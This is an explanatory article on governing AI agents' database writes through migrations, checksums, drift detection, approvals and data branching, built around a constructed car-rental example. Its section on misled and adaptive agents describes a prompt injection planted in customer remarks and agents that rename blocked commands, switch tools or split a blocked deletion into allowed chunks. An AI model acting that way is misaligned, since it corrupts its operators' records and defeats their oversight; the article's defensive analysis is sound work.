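# Controlling what AI agents write to databases: versioned changes, policy checks, approvals and tamper-evident records

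## How an agent's write reaches a database, and where it can be controlled

Most organisations keep their essential records, such as payments, bookings and debts, in databases. Until recently, people and the programs they wrote made nearly all the changes to these records, but AI agents now make some of them. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database client, and responding to the results. It can draft a database change in seconds and, if it has a live connection, execute it. Database change control is the set of practices that govern whether and how a proposed change reaches the production database, the live database that a service and its users depend on.

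A person can discard a wrong answer from an agent that only reads, but a wrong write stays in the records, where other programs go on to use it. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Agentic Data Environments* with a tax agent. Estimating last quarter's revenue changes nothing, but if the agent also reconciles the accounts and files the return, it alters accounting records, overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents. They argue that the gains from such automation build up slowly over many successes, while a failure is abrupt and hard to reverse, so improving average performance helps little as long as a catastrophe remains plausible.

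### Tables, schemas and transactions

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a section of the manual for the widely used open-source database PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row in a table has the same columns, and each column holds one type of data, such as a date or a whole number. The schema is the database's declared structure, which consists of its tables, columns, types and constraints (conditions on the data that the database enforces).

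People and programs change a database with statements in a language called SQL. Schema changes, known as DDL (data definition language), alter the database's structure with commands such as ALTER and DROP. Data changes, known as DML (data manipulation language), alter rows with INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE. A schema change can also delete data. Dropping a column removes every value it held, and adding the column back doesn't restore them.

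Databases group statements into transactions. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* gives the example of a $100 bank payment from Alice to Bob, which takes four updates: one to each customer's balance and one to the total of each customer's branch. If the system crashed after Alice's two updates but before Bob's, Alice would lose $100 that Bob never received. A transaction makes the four updates an all-or-nothing operation. The client opens it with BEGIN and ends it with COMMIT, which makes all the updates permanent and visible together, or ROLLBACK, which cancels them. Other users can't see the updates until the commit.

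Few newcomers expect the default. According to PostgreSQL's *BEGIN*, a client that does not open a transaction works in autocommit mode: the database wraps each statement in a transaction of its own and commits it as soon as it succeeds. ROLLBACK can do nothing for it after that. (Vendors also use "rollback" for a script that tries to reverse a change after it has committed. Such a script can restore a column's definition, but it can restore deleted values only if a copy of them exists somewhere.)

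A constructed example shows how much depends on this. A car-rental firm keeps 200,000 bookings in one table, with each booking's status as a word in a text column. An employee asks an agent to replace the text with a numeric code, and to delete cancelled bookings older than three years. The agent first counts the old cancelled bookings, correctly, and gets 1,840. Then it writes this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ADD COLUMN status_code smallint;
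UPDATE bookings SET status_code = CASE status
    WHEN 'confirmed' THEN 1
    WHEN 'completed' THEN 2
    WHEN 'cancelled' THEN 3 END;
ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN status;
DELETE FROM bookings
    WHERE status_code = 3
    AND return_date < current_date - interval '3 months';
```

The last line should use three years instead of three months. It matches all 61,000 cancelled bookings with a return date more than three months ago. These include the 1,840, but the firm meant to keep the other 59,160, nearly 30 per cent of the table. The statement is valid SQL, names the right table, has a condition and runs without an error. A less obvious hazard is two statements earlier. If the agent's mapping omits a status word that some bookings use, their new code is empty, and dropping the old column removes the only copy of that word.

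After a successful DELETE, PostgreSQL returns the number of rows it removed. In autocommit mode, the agent would see the count of 61,000 only after the deletion had been committed. Inside an open transaction, it would see the count before the commit, and ROLLBACK could still restore the rows if a person or program compared that count with 1,840 before committing.

### Two ways for an agent to write

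The agent in the example can get these statements to the database in two ways. It can save them as a script and open a pull request, which proposes adding the script to the firm's shared code. Colleagues review the script and automated tests check it, and a pipeline (a fixed series of automated steps) later runs it using the pipeline's own credentials. Or the agent can connect to the live database through a tool that accepts SQL and send the statements directly.

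Tianzhou (2026), who writes for Bytebase, a company that sells database change tools, argues in *When the Agent Writes the Migration, Who Approves It?* that code has a built-in safety gate. An agent's code goes to a separate branch and reaches production only when a person merges it. A database reached by a live connection has no such gate, he argues, because ALTER TABLE takes effect as soon as it arrives, with no pending state or merge. This slightly overstates the difference, since an open transaction is a pending state. But a transaction is a weak safeguard against the agent's own misjudgement, because the agent that opened it also decides when to commit it.

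It is hard to establish how much agents write to databases in practice. Tianzhou reports that agents at Stripe, the payments company, open pull requests on a codebase of 30 million lines, and a human must review each one. He also reports that Uber's agent platform produces 11 per cent of the company's merged pull requests. His figures are second-hand, and because they cover code in general, they do not measure how many changes touched a database. Ang and colleagues, writing at about the same time, describe today's data agents as largely read-only. Both accounts could be true if coding agents do most of the writing, as a by-product of changing the software that uses the data, while agents built to answer questions about data still mostly read.

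The route a write takes determines where it can be controlled. A firm could put its rules in the agent's instructions, such as always asking before touching production. Tianzhou holds that an autonomous agent will reason its way around any such rule. He presents this as a recurring theme of an industry meeting but gives no cases or counts. Ang and colleagues make the more careful claim that policies written into prompts work only with some probability and guarantee nothing. A firm could instead confine the agent at the level of the operating system. Tianzhou notes that a control there can detect a network connection to the database's port but cannot distinguish a harmless query from a command that drops an entire schema. He concludes that the control belongs at the point where a change enters the database, where software can parse the SQL. His company sells such a control, but his reasoning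 about the port holds regardless. He leaves out that a network block can stop the agent from connecting directly to the database, which matters because a gate that reads SQL is of little use if the agent can bypass it.

### An older practice with a new kind of author

The script route is much older than language models. Fowler and Sadalage's 2003 essay *Evolutionary Database Design* describes how a team could keep altering a database while building software on top of it. Its main example is Atlas, a project with almost 100 people and over 200 tables. Each developer had a private copy of the database to experiment in. A developer who needed a schema change took it to the database administrator, who could raise problems the developer had missed. The administrator applied each change with a small SQL script containing both the DDL and the DML, rather than by hand. The team kept every script,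 which gave it a complete log of changes that it could use to bring any older copy up to date. For what Fowler and Sadalage call destructive changes, those that could break existing code, the team gave extra warning and chose a safer time.

Atlas already had, in substance, many of today's controls: a written proposal, a trial on a private copy, review by a second person, and a record. But its conditions were easier. It served a single application, its production databases did not have to run around the clock, and the author of a change was a colleague who sat near the administrator and could explain what he wanted.

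The practice spread under the name of database change management, with the aim of stopping database work from delaying or breaking releases. Its scripts became known as migrations. *Database change management*, guidance from the software delivery research programme DORA, describes the form that is now usual. Each migration has a sequence number, and each database has a table listing the migrations it has received, so a tool can apply the missing ones in order. DORA recommends testing every schema change on data that resembles production, and adding new structures beside old ones instead of replacing them at once. Under this advice, the rental firm would keep its text column for a while after adding the code column. DORA names Liquibase as one tool for this work, and an IBM tutorial on automation presents it as a way to apply changes consistently from a build server with little human intervention.

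The company Liquibase now sells the same machinery as a way to control AI. In November 2025 it announced "AI governance capabilities" for its commercial product, including policy checks that block destructive AI-generated changes, enforced approvals, tamper-evident audit trails and detection of drift (differences between the schema described in the versioned files and the database's actual schema). *For Financial Institutions, AI Governance Must Reach the Database Layer* (2026), an April post by Liquibase's marketing chief, says database change management has begun to look like "a strategic control layer for AI-era delivery". In June Liquibase released a server that lets AI assistants draft changes in its format and runs the checks before anything reaches production. Tianzhou, arguing for Bytebase the same month, writes that "None of this is new machinery"; the only difference is that AI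 now writes the changes.

These are sales documents, and the statistic cited alongside them is sales material too. It comes from a vendor survey, Liquibase's *2026 State of Database Change Governance* (2026), in which 96.5 per cent of organisations let AI interact with production databases and 7.7 per cent report governance that software enforces fully and in real time. The 426 respondents came from Liquibase's own community, so they already take an interest in this kind of tool. The survey is decent evidence that AI tools have reached production data in that community, but because "interact" includes reading, it is poor evidence of how often they change that data.

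### The path of a controlled change

Vendors divide the process differently. Tianzhou includes automated review, approval, staged rollout and audit, and Liquibase adds version control, separation of duties and drift detection. Ang and colleagues, who approach the problem from database research, put the most emphasis on letting the agent experiment in an isolated copy first. Together, their accounts give six stages.

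| Stage | What happens | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent writes the change as a file and does not run it | Immediate, unseen execution |
| Rehearse | A pipeline runs the file on an isolated copy of the data | Statements that fail, run for too long or touch far more rows than the agent expected |
| Check | Automated rules examine the statements and, in some systems, the rehearsal's results | Forms known to be dangerous, such as a DELETE with no condition |
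| Approve | A responsible person accepts this exact change | A change that runs correctly and that the organisation does not want |
| Execute | A pipeline runs the approved file with its own credentials, and the database applies its constraints | Statements that differ from the approved ones; rows that break a declared rule |
| Record | The pipeline stores the text, author, checks, approval and result | Nothing in this change; it lets people trace the damage and notice changes that took another route |

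The rental firm's deletion would get past many of these controls. A rule that blocks deletions without a condition would allow it, because it has one. An approver who sees only the SQL would have to notice the word "months" in the last line of a routine script. The rehearsal is most likely to expose the mistake, because it counts the rows deleted, but it needs a copy with realistic data; a test database of forty invented bookings might lose two rows and look fine. Even with realistic data, the 61,000 has to be compared with the 1,840 before the mistake is visible. The stages therefore depend on one another. A rehearsal can't stop the deletion if its result never reaches the approver, and an approval protects the firm only if the pipeline then runs the text that the approver read.

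On the live connection none of the stages exists unless somebody builds it in. What remains is whatever the database itself will refuse.

### Mistaken, misled and adaptive agents

How well controls on the write path work also depends on why the write is bad. The agent in the example is pursuing the firm's goal but has got a condition wrong. Ang and colleagues point out that agents with entirely legitimate access can corrupt records or insert invented ones, and describe a hypothetical expenses agent that enters a Porsche for which no receipt exists. Access control does not prevent this, because the agent was allowed to write to that table. A mistaken agent still reports its expectations honestly, so the 1,840 rows it said it expected are a useful check on the result. Refusing the write with a clear reason will also often lead the agent to the right statement.

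A misled agent has followed instructions in text that it was only supposed to read. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. Suppose the rental firm's table also has a column for customers' remarks, and the agent reads some of them to work out what an odd status word means. One remark tells any automated system to mark the customer's unpaid bookings as settled. An agent that complies will produce a small, well-formed UPDATE, perhaps affecting three rows, with a plausible explanation. Checks on row counts and rules about dangerous forms of statement are unlikely to catch it. An approver who relies on the agent's summary is indirectly relying on what the customer wrote.

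An adaptive agent changes its next attempt in response to a refusal or to what it learns about the controls. This is harmless when the agent is correcting a mistake, but dangerous when it is pursuing an aim its operator did not set. Tianzhou describes agents that rename a blocked command, switch to another tool, or split the work into steps that each comply with the rules. For example, if a limit of 5,000 rows blocks a deletion of 61,000, the agent can split it into thirteen deletions that the limit allows. A control that catches nine bad writes in ten prevents most of the damage from mistakes, but an agent that can keep trying needs only one write to get through.

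## Schema changes kept as versioned files

If the rental firm's agent takes the script route, its four statements go into a file with a name such as `V214__status_code.sql`. The firm keeps that file in version control beside its application code, along with the 213 earlier migrations. A migration tool runs the files in order, and running all of them on an empty database should produce the same structure as production. Three widely used tools are Liquibase, Redgate's Flyway, and Atlas (unrelated to the 2003 project of the same name).

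### One run of a migration tool

The tools differ in detail, but a run goes roughly like this:

1. The tool reads the migration files and puts them in order. Flyway takes the order from the version number in each file name. Liquibase reads a changelog, which is a list of units called changesets, and according to Liquibase's *databasechangelog table* the combination of id, author and file name is unique to each.
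2. It takes a lock, so that two runs cannot apply the same change at once. Liquibase's *What is the DATABASECHANGELOGLOCK table?* describes a small table in which the tool sets a LOCKED column to 1, and a second run waits until the first has finished. If a run crashes, the 1 can stay behind until somebody clears it.
3. It compares the files with the database's own table of applied migrations. Flyway ignores files at or below the current version and treats the rest as pending, as SQLServerCentral's *Exploring the Flyway Schema History Table* explains.
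4. It recomputes a checksum, a short code calculated from the text, for every change it has already applied, and stops if one differs from the stored value. Redgate's *Flyway's Validate Command Explained Simply* adds two more checks: for applied files that have disappeared, and for new files that somebody has inserted with an old version number.
5. It executes the pending files in order. By default Atlas fails if it finds a file that someone added out of order, according to Atlas' *Applying Schema Migrations*.
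6. It records what it ran, when, under which account, with which checksum and with what result.
7. It releases the lock.

The table in step 6 records only the changes that Flyway made, although Redgate's *Flyway schema history table* says users can think of it as "a complete audit trail of all changes performed against the schema". Similarly, the lock blocks only other runs of the migration tool, so any other client can still write. When a pipeline runs the file, the record normally shows the pipeline's account, so the firm has to check version control to find out which agent or employee wrote the change.

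### What a checksum catches

Suppose the firm notices a week later that V214 deleted too much, and asks the agent to fix it. The agent changes "3 months" to "3 years" in the file. The file now describes a deletion that never happened. If the firm restored an old backup and brought it up to date by running the edited files, the restored database would have 59,160 more bookings than production.

The next run would stop at step 4, where Liquibase prints the old and new checksums. Liquibase's *What is a Changeset checksum?* explains that the tool stops because it cannot identify what changed and the database may not be in the expected state. The agent should have written a new file instead of editing V214.

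People sometimes have good reasons to edit an applied file, so every tool has a way round the check. In Liquibase a user can blank the stored checksum, list the new one as valid, or clear all the stored checksums at once. Flyway has a repair command that resets the history to accept the edited file. Redgate's *Validate* presents the check as a way to detect accidental changes, and that is a fair description. Its checksum for SQL files is a CRC32, a 32-bit error-detecting code, and anyone who wants to can construct a different text with the same value. A writer with access to the history table doesn't even need to, because it can alter the stored value. (Hash chains with copies held elsewhere are meant for that problem.)

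Atlas also stores checksums in the migration directory itself, in a file called `atlas.sum`. According to Atlas' *Migration Directory Integrity File*, the file has one line per migration and a first line that covers the whole directory. Its main purpose is to expose parallel work. Suppose two teams each write a migration that creates a table called `inventory`. The migrations are in separate files, so the version control system reports no conflict, both pass review, and the second one fails in production. With `atlas.sum`, both teams change the same first line, so the second team cannot merge until it has dealt with the first team's change. Several agents working on one codebase could produce the same collision. Atlas can resolve the conflict over file order automatically, but a separate check of the scripts has to catch the duplicate `inventory` table.

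The directory file is easy to update to match an edited migration. Ent's *custom migrations*, a guide for a programming framework that uses Atlas, shows that Atlas refuses to run a migration that a developer has edited by hand, but the error message includes the command that recalculates the sums, `atlas migrate hash`. An agent that reads the message is likely to run the command. A reviewer who checks the pull request could still see the edit.

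More important for the rental firm, a checksum only shows whether a file has changed since it was first applied, and the original V214 has not been applied before. The tool computes the file's first checksum, runs the script, which deletes 61,000 bookings, and records a success. Every later run confirms that the file hasn't changed. Reviewers, and the automated rules that run on the script, have to check what a new file does.

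### Ordered scripts and declared schemas

So far, the agent has written the steps of each schema change itself. A declarative tool instead computes the steps from a description of the schema the team wants. Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, calls SQL migrations imperative because they give the individual steps.

Atlas can compare the desired schema with the existing migrations and save the difference as a new migration file, which then goes through the usual review. It can also compare the desired schema with the target database and apply the difference there. Atlas recommends that agents edit only the schema description and let the tool generate the SQL. It argues that the same schema change should produce the same migration whichever model is used, with tables, views and triggers in dependency order.

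A script computed by a comparison tool leaves the author less room to introduce a wrong statement. That is a real advantage, though vendors overstate it. Any script saved in a file runs the same text every time, whether a person, a model or a comparison tool wrote it. Yet Gee, in *Introducing the Flyway MCP Server*, a guest post on Redgate's site, says AI cannot produce the same script twice and offers Flyway as the layer that makes the result deterministic.

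A schema description covers only the structure of a database, not its rows. If the agent replaces `status` with `status_code` in the description, the description doesn't include the fact that 1 means confirmed. A tool that only computed the difference would add `status_code` and drop `status`, leaving 200,000 bookings with no status. Somebody still has to write the UPDATE that fills in the codes and the DELETE that removes old cancellations, and these are the two statements in which the agent can make mistakes. Atlas has a separate feature for them, Data Scripts, with its own tests and assertions.

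### How tools detect drift

A migration tool records the changes it makes to a database but does not automatically detect changes made by anyone else. Atlas' *Pre-Apply Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations* explains that the ordinary apply command relies on its table of applied changes and runs the next file without inspecting the database again. Atlas' *drift detection* lists the usual ways the database comes to differ from that record: an engineer runs an ALTER by hand during an emergency, a second tool writes to the same database, or somebody applies a patch and never adds it to the files.

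Atlas' *Schema Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations* describes a command that finds such changes. It reads the last applied version from the database, works out the schema that the files define at that version, compares it with the database's actual schema, and lists every object that differs. It treats later files as pending, so it does not report them as drift. The command takes the same lock as a migration run and changes nothing. If it finds a difference, it returns an error code, which a pipeline can use to stop. A team can run the command on a schedule. Atlas' *Database Schema Drift Detection for Versioned Migrations* describes another option, in which the tool makes the comparison at the start of each deployment and blocks the migration if the database has drifted.

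Suppose an agent with a live connection drops a constraint on `bookings` because it keeps rejecting an update. The next drift check would report the missing constraint, but not who dropped it. If the agent restored the constraint before the check ran, the check would find nothing, even though bad rows might have been written in the meantime.

Liquibase's product page *Govern AI-Generated Database Change* says that drift detection helps identify AI-assisted changes that bypass the governed workflow. That is plausible for changes to structure, but a schema comparison can't detect changes to rows. The bookings table has the same columns, types and constraints after losing 61,000 rows as it had before.

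### What a reverse script can bring back

Many migration tools let a team write a second script that undoes the first. In an example from Redgate's *Undo migrations*, the forward file creates a table of cars, adds a driving-licence column to the table of owners and inserts one brand, DeLorean. The undo file deletes the brand, then drops the column and the table. This restores the old schema exactly, because the forward file only added things. It also deletes any car records or licence numbers that users entered after the forward file ran.

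Reversing a removal is harder. For the rental firm, the four statements would reverse as follows.

| Statement already applied | Reverse | What the firm gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Add `status_code` | Drop it | The old structure, without any codes written since |
| Fill `status_code` from `status` | Empty it | The earlier state, if `status` still exists |
| Drop `status` | Add it again | An empty column. The firm can rebuild "confirmed", "completed" and "cancelled" from the codes, but not a word that the mapping left out |
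| Delete 61,000 bookings | Insert them again | Nothing, unless a copy exists elsewhere |

When an SQL file drops a table or column, Liquibase's tool for AI-written changes cannot safely infer the rollback statements. It inserts a placeholder comment instead, and the user has to supply the statements.

A second weakness, which Redgate also points out, is that undo scripts are written for migrations that succeeded completely. Some databases cannot run schema changes inside a transaction, so a file of ten statements may fail at the fifth and leave the database in a state that the undo script does not cover.

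Atlas (2024) goes further and calls pre-written reverse scripts a myth. It argues that running one can lose users' data, so engineers have to assess the situation and find another way, even though modern deployment is supposed to proceed without manual intervention. Atlas has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells an alternative, but the criticism is sound. Its tool, described in *Down Migrations*, computes the reverse steps from the database's current state, even when a migration was only partly applied, and by default first checks that the plan would not delete data. Prisma's tool prompts for confirmation before it plans a rollback that drops a column, but Prisma's *rollbacks and recovery* also shows an option that confirms in advance, which an agent writing the command can add itself.

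These checks prevent a rollback from causing further loss, but they don't recover data that was already lost. For that, Redgate recommends a tested backup, preferably a storage snapshot, which doesn't depend on any migration script being correct.

### Expanding first and contracting later

Since a dropped column is so hard to recover, it makes sense to drop it last. DORA's name for keeping the old structure beside the new one is parallel change; another common name is expand and contract, because the team contracts the schema again once nothing uses the old structure. For the firm's status column the sequence is:

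1. One migration adds `status_code` and leaves `status` alone.
2. The firm releases a version of its application that writes both columns. It reads the code if there is one and otherwise falls back on the word.
3. A second migration fills in the codes for existing bookings.
4. Somebody checks for bookings that still have no code.
5. The application stops reading the old column, and later stops writing it.
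6. A final migration, perhaps weeks afterwards, drops `status`.

The fourth step catches any status word that the agent's mapping left out. This query does it:

```sql
SELECT status, count(*) FROM bookings
WHERE status_code IS NULL
GROUP BY status;
```

If it returns 412 bookings marked "no-show", the agent has overlooked that word and can still add a fourth code for it. DORA also notes that the firm can go back to the previous version of its application without reversing anything in the database, because the old column is still there and up to date. The drawback is that the application is more complex while it has to handle both columns.

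Contracting is still irreversible, so the team needs good reason to believe that nobody reads the old column. DORA warns that several applications often share one schema. At the rental firm, a monthly report might read `status` directly, which a search of the booking application's code would not reveal. A careful team might rename the column first and wait to see whether anything breaks, since renaming it back loses no data.

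The pattern is a reason to put the DELETE in its own file, though it does not make the deletion any more accurate. A reviewer can then reject the DELETE without holding up the status codes, and the firm can build in the same delay by moving old cancellations to an archive table and dropping that table a month later. If 61,000 rows end up in the archive instead of 1,840, someone may notice during that month.

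### How strong the evidence for versioning is

DORA reports that teams that do well at continuous delivery (keeping software ready to release at any time) store database changes as scripts in version control and manage them the same way as application changes. These teams also discuss changes with the people who run the production database, and everyone can see which changes are pending. DORA says such practices "predict performance outcomes".

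DORA's guidance gives no sample size, year, study design or effect size, which makes the finding hard to weigh. The finding is an association, and well-run teams may well do many things right at once. The outcomes were delivery performance and availability. DORA did not report whether versioned scripts reduce wrong deletions, and its guidance does not discuss changes written by agents. The better reason for using files with agents is that other people and programs can examine a file before it runs.

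### What the 2026 integrations let an agent do

All three tools now have an interface for AI agents. Two use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents call tools offered by a separate server.

Redgate (2026) announced its server for Flyway in July, and it is still a preview. According to Redgate's *Flyway MCP Server*, an agent can compare the development database with the files, generate migration scripts, and apply changes to two databases that the project's configuration names as development and shadow (a scratch database for building scripts). The agent cannot use the server to run Flyway's own commands directly or modify the configuration. Gee's post describes the product less precisely, as exposing Flyway's own commands to the agent, and says that AI-written changes have no separate path around review. The documentation warns that the limits apply only to the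 server's tools, and fail if the development setting points at another database or if the agent edits the configuration file by other means. The second exception is broad because coding agents routinely edit files.

Liquibase's AI Changelog Generator, as documented in May 2026, turns a plain-language request into a changeset and returns it to the user's editor or chat. It has 19 tools, including one for raw SQL. The generator tests each changeset on H2, a small database that runs in the computer's memory, before returning it. This test catches syntax errors and references to missing tables. Because the H2 database contains no bookings, the test cannot show that a deletion would match 61,000 of them in the real one.

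Atlas supplies instruction files, called skills, that teach coding agents to use the Atlas command line. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the skill includes a list of commands that run without asking the user. Most of these commands only read, but the list includes `atlas migrate hash`, so the agent can edit a migration file and recalculate its checksum without a prompt. Claude Code still asks the user before applying a migration to a target database. Other agents ignore the list and use their own permission settings.

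Atlas advises against connecting the agent to a production database during initial setup, and leaves production deployments to the user. Its example of a routine data change is less strict. The agent writes a script that fills in a column of email addresses, tests it, and then runs it against production. The command is not on the pre-approved list, so Claude Code would normally ask for approval first, but the person approving it sees only the script's name and must already know what the script does.

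None of these integrations removes the agent's other tools. If the rental firm's agent also has a live connection to production, it can run the DELETE there directly, with no file to review and no entry in the table of applied changes.

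## Trial runs on a branch of the data

A trial run would expose the mistake in V214, but only if it ran on a copy of the real bookings. A full copy of a large database takes a long time to make and doubles the storage, and PostgreSQL's own method of cloning a database doesn't work while anyone else is connected to the original. A branch is a writable version of the database that shares its unchanged data with the original, so a pipeline can create one quickly while production keeps running.

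### Sharing data instead of copying it

Branching depends on storage that keeps old versions. If a system never overwrites a piece of data, a new branch needs only a pointer to the version it starts from. When a row on the branch changes, the system writes a new copy of the piece that contains it, and production keeps using the old piece. This is called copy-on-write. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for branchable databases, describes how several systems do it.

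Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, logs every change and can rebuild any page, the block in which PostgreSQL stores rows, as it stood at any point in that log. A branch starts from one point in the log and records later changes in its own log. According to Neon's *Which Postgres platforms support branching a database like Git?*, creating a branch takes seconds whatever the size of the database and adds no storage until the first write to the branch. Each branch gets its own database server, so a heavy query there does not slow production.

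Dolt stores its data as a tree and identifies each piece of the tree by a hash of its contents. A branch is a name for one root. Changing a row copies only the piece that holds it and the pieces between that piece and the root, and the rest stays shared. Identical pieces have identical hashes, so Dolt can compare two branches quickly by skipping pieces whose hashes match.

GitLake is built for a lakehouse, a system that keeps tables as files in cloud storage for analysis. Its tables use an open format called Apache Iceberg, in which every write creates a new, unchangeable snapshot. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a commit, which records each table's current snapshot at a given moment. A branch is a movable pointer to a commit.

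In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cloned a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds with 314 KB of new storage, while an ordinary copy took 115 seconds and 34 GB. (Six of the seven authors work for MatrixOrigin, which makes the database they tested.) But a branch saves storage only while it differs little from its source. V214 writes a code into all 200,000 bookings, so its branch would soon hold its own copy of most of the table.

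Some products offer branches that don't include the production data. According to Neon, a Supabase competitor, branches that a team creates through Supabase's GitHub integration start without production data and are filled from a file of sample rows. A trial of V214 on such a branch would not reveal the mistake.

### The rental firm's migration on a branch

With the real data included, the trial run goes like this:

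1. The pipeline creates a branch from the current state of production, which continues to take bookings.
2. It runs V214 on the branch. PostgreSQL reports that the UPDATE changed 200,000 rows and the DELETE removed 61,000.
3. The pipeline compares the 61,000 with the 1,840 that the agent had counted beforehand, and stops.
4. The agent queries the branch's parent for the missing bookings, finds that nearly all of them are less than three years old, and corrects the file. Since no production database has applied V214 yet, editing it does no harm.
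5. The pipeline discards the branch, creates a fresh one and runs the corrected file, which removes 1,840 rows.

Production has lost nothing, and nobody had to spot the word "months", but the trial did depend on the agent's earlier count.

The data on the branch does not move to production after the trial. Neon has no merge operation, and Xata, another PostgreSQL service with branches, tells users to test a migration on a child branch and then apply the same migration separately to the target. The migration therefore runs in production on data that has changed since the trial. A few more cancelled bookings pass the three-year mark every day, so a count of 1,843 the next morning would be normal. A careful pipeline would run the DELETE in production inside an open transaction, compare the new count with the trial's, and commit only if the two are close.

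A branch also lacks production's users. Dropping a column requires an exclusive lock on the table, which PostgreSQL grants at once on the branch because nobody else is using the table. In production, the statement may have to wait for a long query to finish, and every later query on the bookings would wait behind it. The trial would not reveal this delay. It would also miss the monthly report that still reads `status`, unless somebody ran the report on the branch too.

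If the wrong deletion did reach production, the firm could use the same storage to undo it. Neon's *The building blocks* describes recovering deleted data by creating a branch from an earlier point in time. The firm could branch from the minute before the deletion and copy the 59,160 bookings back, which no reverse script could do. This works only while the service retains the history, which takes up storage.

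### How merging data differs from merging code

Dolt, GitLake and Git4Data can also merge a branch back. The idea comes from Git, the version control system that most programmers use. Unlike the main copy of a program, which changes only when someone merges into it, the bookings table changes every minute. Replacing it with the branch would therefore discard every booking made since the branch began.

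Git compares files line by line. Database rows have no meaningful order, so Git4Data matches them by primary key, the column that identifies each row. It then compares the row as it was at the moment of branching, as it is now in production and as it is on the branch. The results for a single booking are as follows.

| Change in production | Change on the branch | Result of the merge |
|---|---|---|
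| None | Deleted | The booking disappears |
| New return date | None | The new return date stays |
| Marked completed | Marked completed | Marked completed |
| New return date | New status code | Conflict |

The last row is a conflict even though the changes affect different columns, because Git4Data resolves conflicts by whole rows. The user chooses in advance whether the merge stops at a conflict, keeps production's row or keeps the branch's row. An agent whose merge failed could retry it with the last option and overwrite the return date that a customer had changed in the meantime.

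A merge without conflicts can also be wrong. Suppose two agents on separate branches each book the same car for the same weekend. They insert rows with different keys, so both merges succeed and the car is double-booked. Changes to separate rows can together break a constraint that neither change breaks alone, which Gou and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Programmers test the merged version of a program because two edits can merge cleanly and still make it fail. The same kind of test works for data, provided that it runs on the merged rows and not only on each branch.

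Changes to a table's structure are harder still, because Git4Data can compare and merge two versions of a table only if their schemas are compatible. V214 adds one column and drops another, which is a further reason to put the DELETE in its own file. Comparing production with a branch where only the DELETE has run would list the deleted bookings row by row, and a reviewer could sort them by date. A row-level comparison would also show the three unpaid bookings that a misled agent had marked as settled.

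### Publishing several tables at once

A PostgreSQL transaction can cover many tables, but Iceberg guarantees all-or-nothing changes for only one table at a time. This is a problem for a lakehouse, where most writes come from pipelines that build tables from other tables. Suppose the rental firm's nightly pipeline cleans the bookings, uses them to compute revenue by office, and then builds a summary for managers. If it fails after the first table, the managers' dashboard may combine tonight's bookings with yesterday's revenue, and nothing in the tables will show the mismatch.

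Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, describe how Bauplan, the commercial platform that contains GitLake, avoids this. For every run, the platform

1. creates a temporary branch from the target branch,
2. writes all the pipeline's tables to the temporary branch,
3. runs the data tests there, and
4. merges the temporary branch into the target and deletes it, but only if no step or test failed.

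The merge changes the entries in a central catalogue that determine which snapshots the main branch refers to, without rewriting any data files. The catalogue makes this change in one step, so readers see either all three new tables or all three old ones. After a failure, the temporary branch stays open so that people can inspect it.

Sheng, Wang and colleagues tested this reasoning with a model of commits, branches and runs in Alloy, a tool that searches small cases of a design for violations of a stated rule, and found one. In the rental firm's case, a nightly run writes the new bookings table and then fails, which leaves its branch open. An agent creates a new branch from that one, makes an unrelated change and merges the result into main. Main now has tonight's bookings with yesterday's revenue, which the temporary branches should have prevented. Each of these operations is allowed. The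 guarantee covers a run's own merge but not branches created from a failed run's branch.

One fix is to hide failed branches, much as PostgreSQL hides the work of an aborted transaction. Sheng and colleagues hesitate to do this because starting from a failed branch is sometimes useful. An agent that has fixed the revenue step could continue from there with the second table, without recomputing the first. The harmful case starts the same way, but the agent merges without rebuilding the later tables. A platform could perhaps refuse to merge any descendant of a failed run until the remaining steps have succeeded on it. Sheng and colleagues leave the question to future work.

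### Reported speed and failed benchmarks

Sheng, Wang and colleagues report that organisations on Bauplan create hundreds of thousands of branches a week. Creating one takes about 80 milliseconds at the 95th percentile, and about one merge attempt in 10,000 ends in a conflict. These figures come from Bauplan's own records, and three of the six authors work there. The authors explain that conflicts are rare because pipelines generate the tables from code, so two branches collide only when people or agents change the same code at the same time. Staff and customers who edit individual bookings all day would probably collide more often. The conflict rate also doesn't count bad merges that go through without a conflict, as the one in the Alloy counterexample would have.

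BranchBench reports much worse results. Ang, Durand and colleagues at Columbia University tested Neon, Xata, TigerData, DoltgreSQL (a PostgreSQL-compatible version of Dolt), and two methods built into PostgreSQL. They simulated five kinds of agent work: software development, reproducing a failure, cleaning data, searching a tree of possible actions, and running many random simulations. None of the systems completed all five within the two-hour limit for each. DoltgreSQL completed three and Neon completed one.

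In the tree search, ten workers each had to complete 100 steps. In each step, a worker created a branch, changed some data, ran a query to score the result and, one time in ten, deleted the branch. Neon finished 33 of the 1,000 steps, and DoltgreSQL finished 170.

Neon and DoltgreSQL failed for different reasons. Neon's hosted service allowed at most 20 live branches at once, because each needs its own server, and returned errors beyond that limit. Its 3 per cent is therefore mostly due to the quota. DoltgreSQL keeps all its branches on one machine and creates them almost instantly, but its reads slowed steadily as branches and changes accumulated. Across the whole study, Ang and colleagues found Neon 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, while Dolt's reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower.

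GitLake's figures are consistent with these results because the two papers measured different things on different kinds of system. The 80 milliseconds is the time needed to record a pointer, while BranchBench timed whole cycles of connecting, writing and querying. GitLake's branches have no servers attached, and its pipelines rewrite tables in large batches, where a short delay hardly matters. Neon and Dolt are transactional databases, built for constant small changes to single rows. Sheng and colleagues concede that Bauplan's run protocol may suit very frequent, fine-grained updates less well. BranchBench excluded analytical systems, including Bauplan.

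More encouragingly, Gou and colleagues reported in September 2026 that Git4Data had completed all five BranchBench workflows, including the 1,000-agent simulation in 400 seconds. But they ran the tree search with five agents and only 20 steps, compared with 1,000 steps in the original. Git4Data finished this smaller search in 40 seconds or less, and the MySQL-compatible version of Dolt also finished it, in about 410 seconds. The test doesn't establish that Git4Data could complete the original search.

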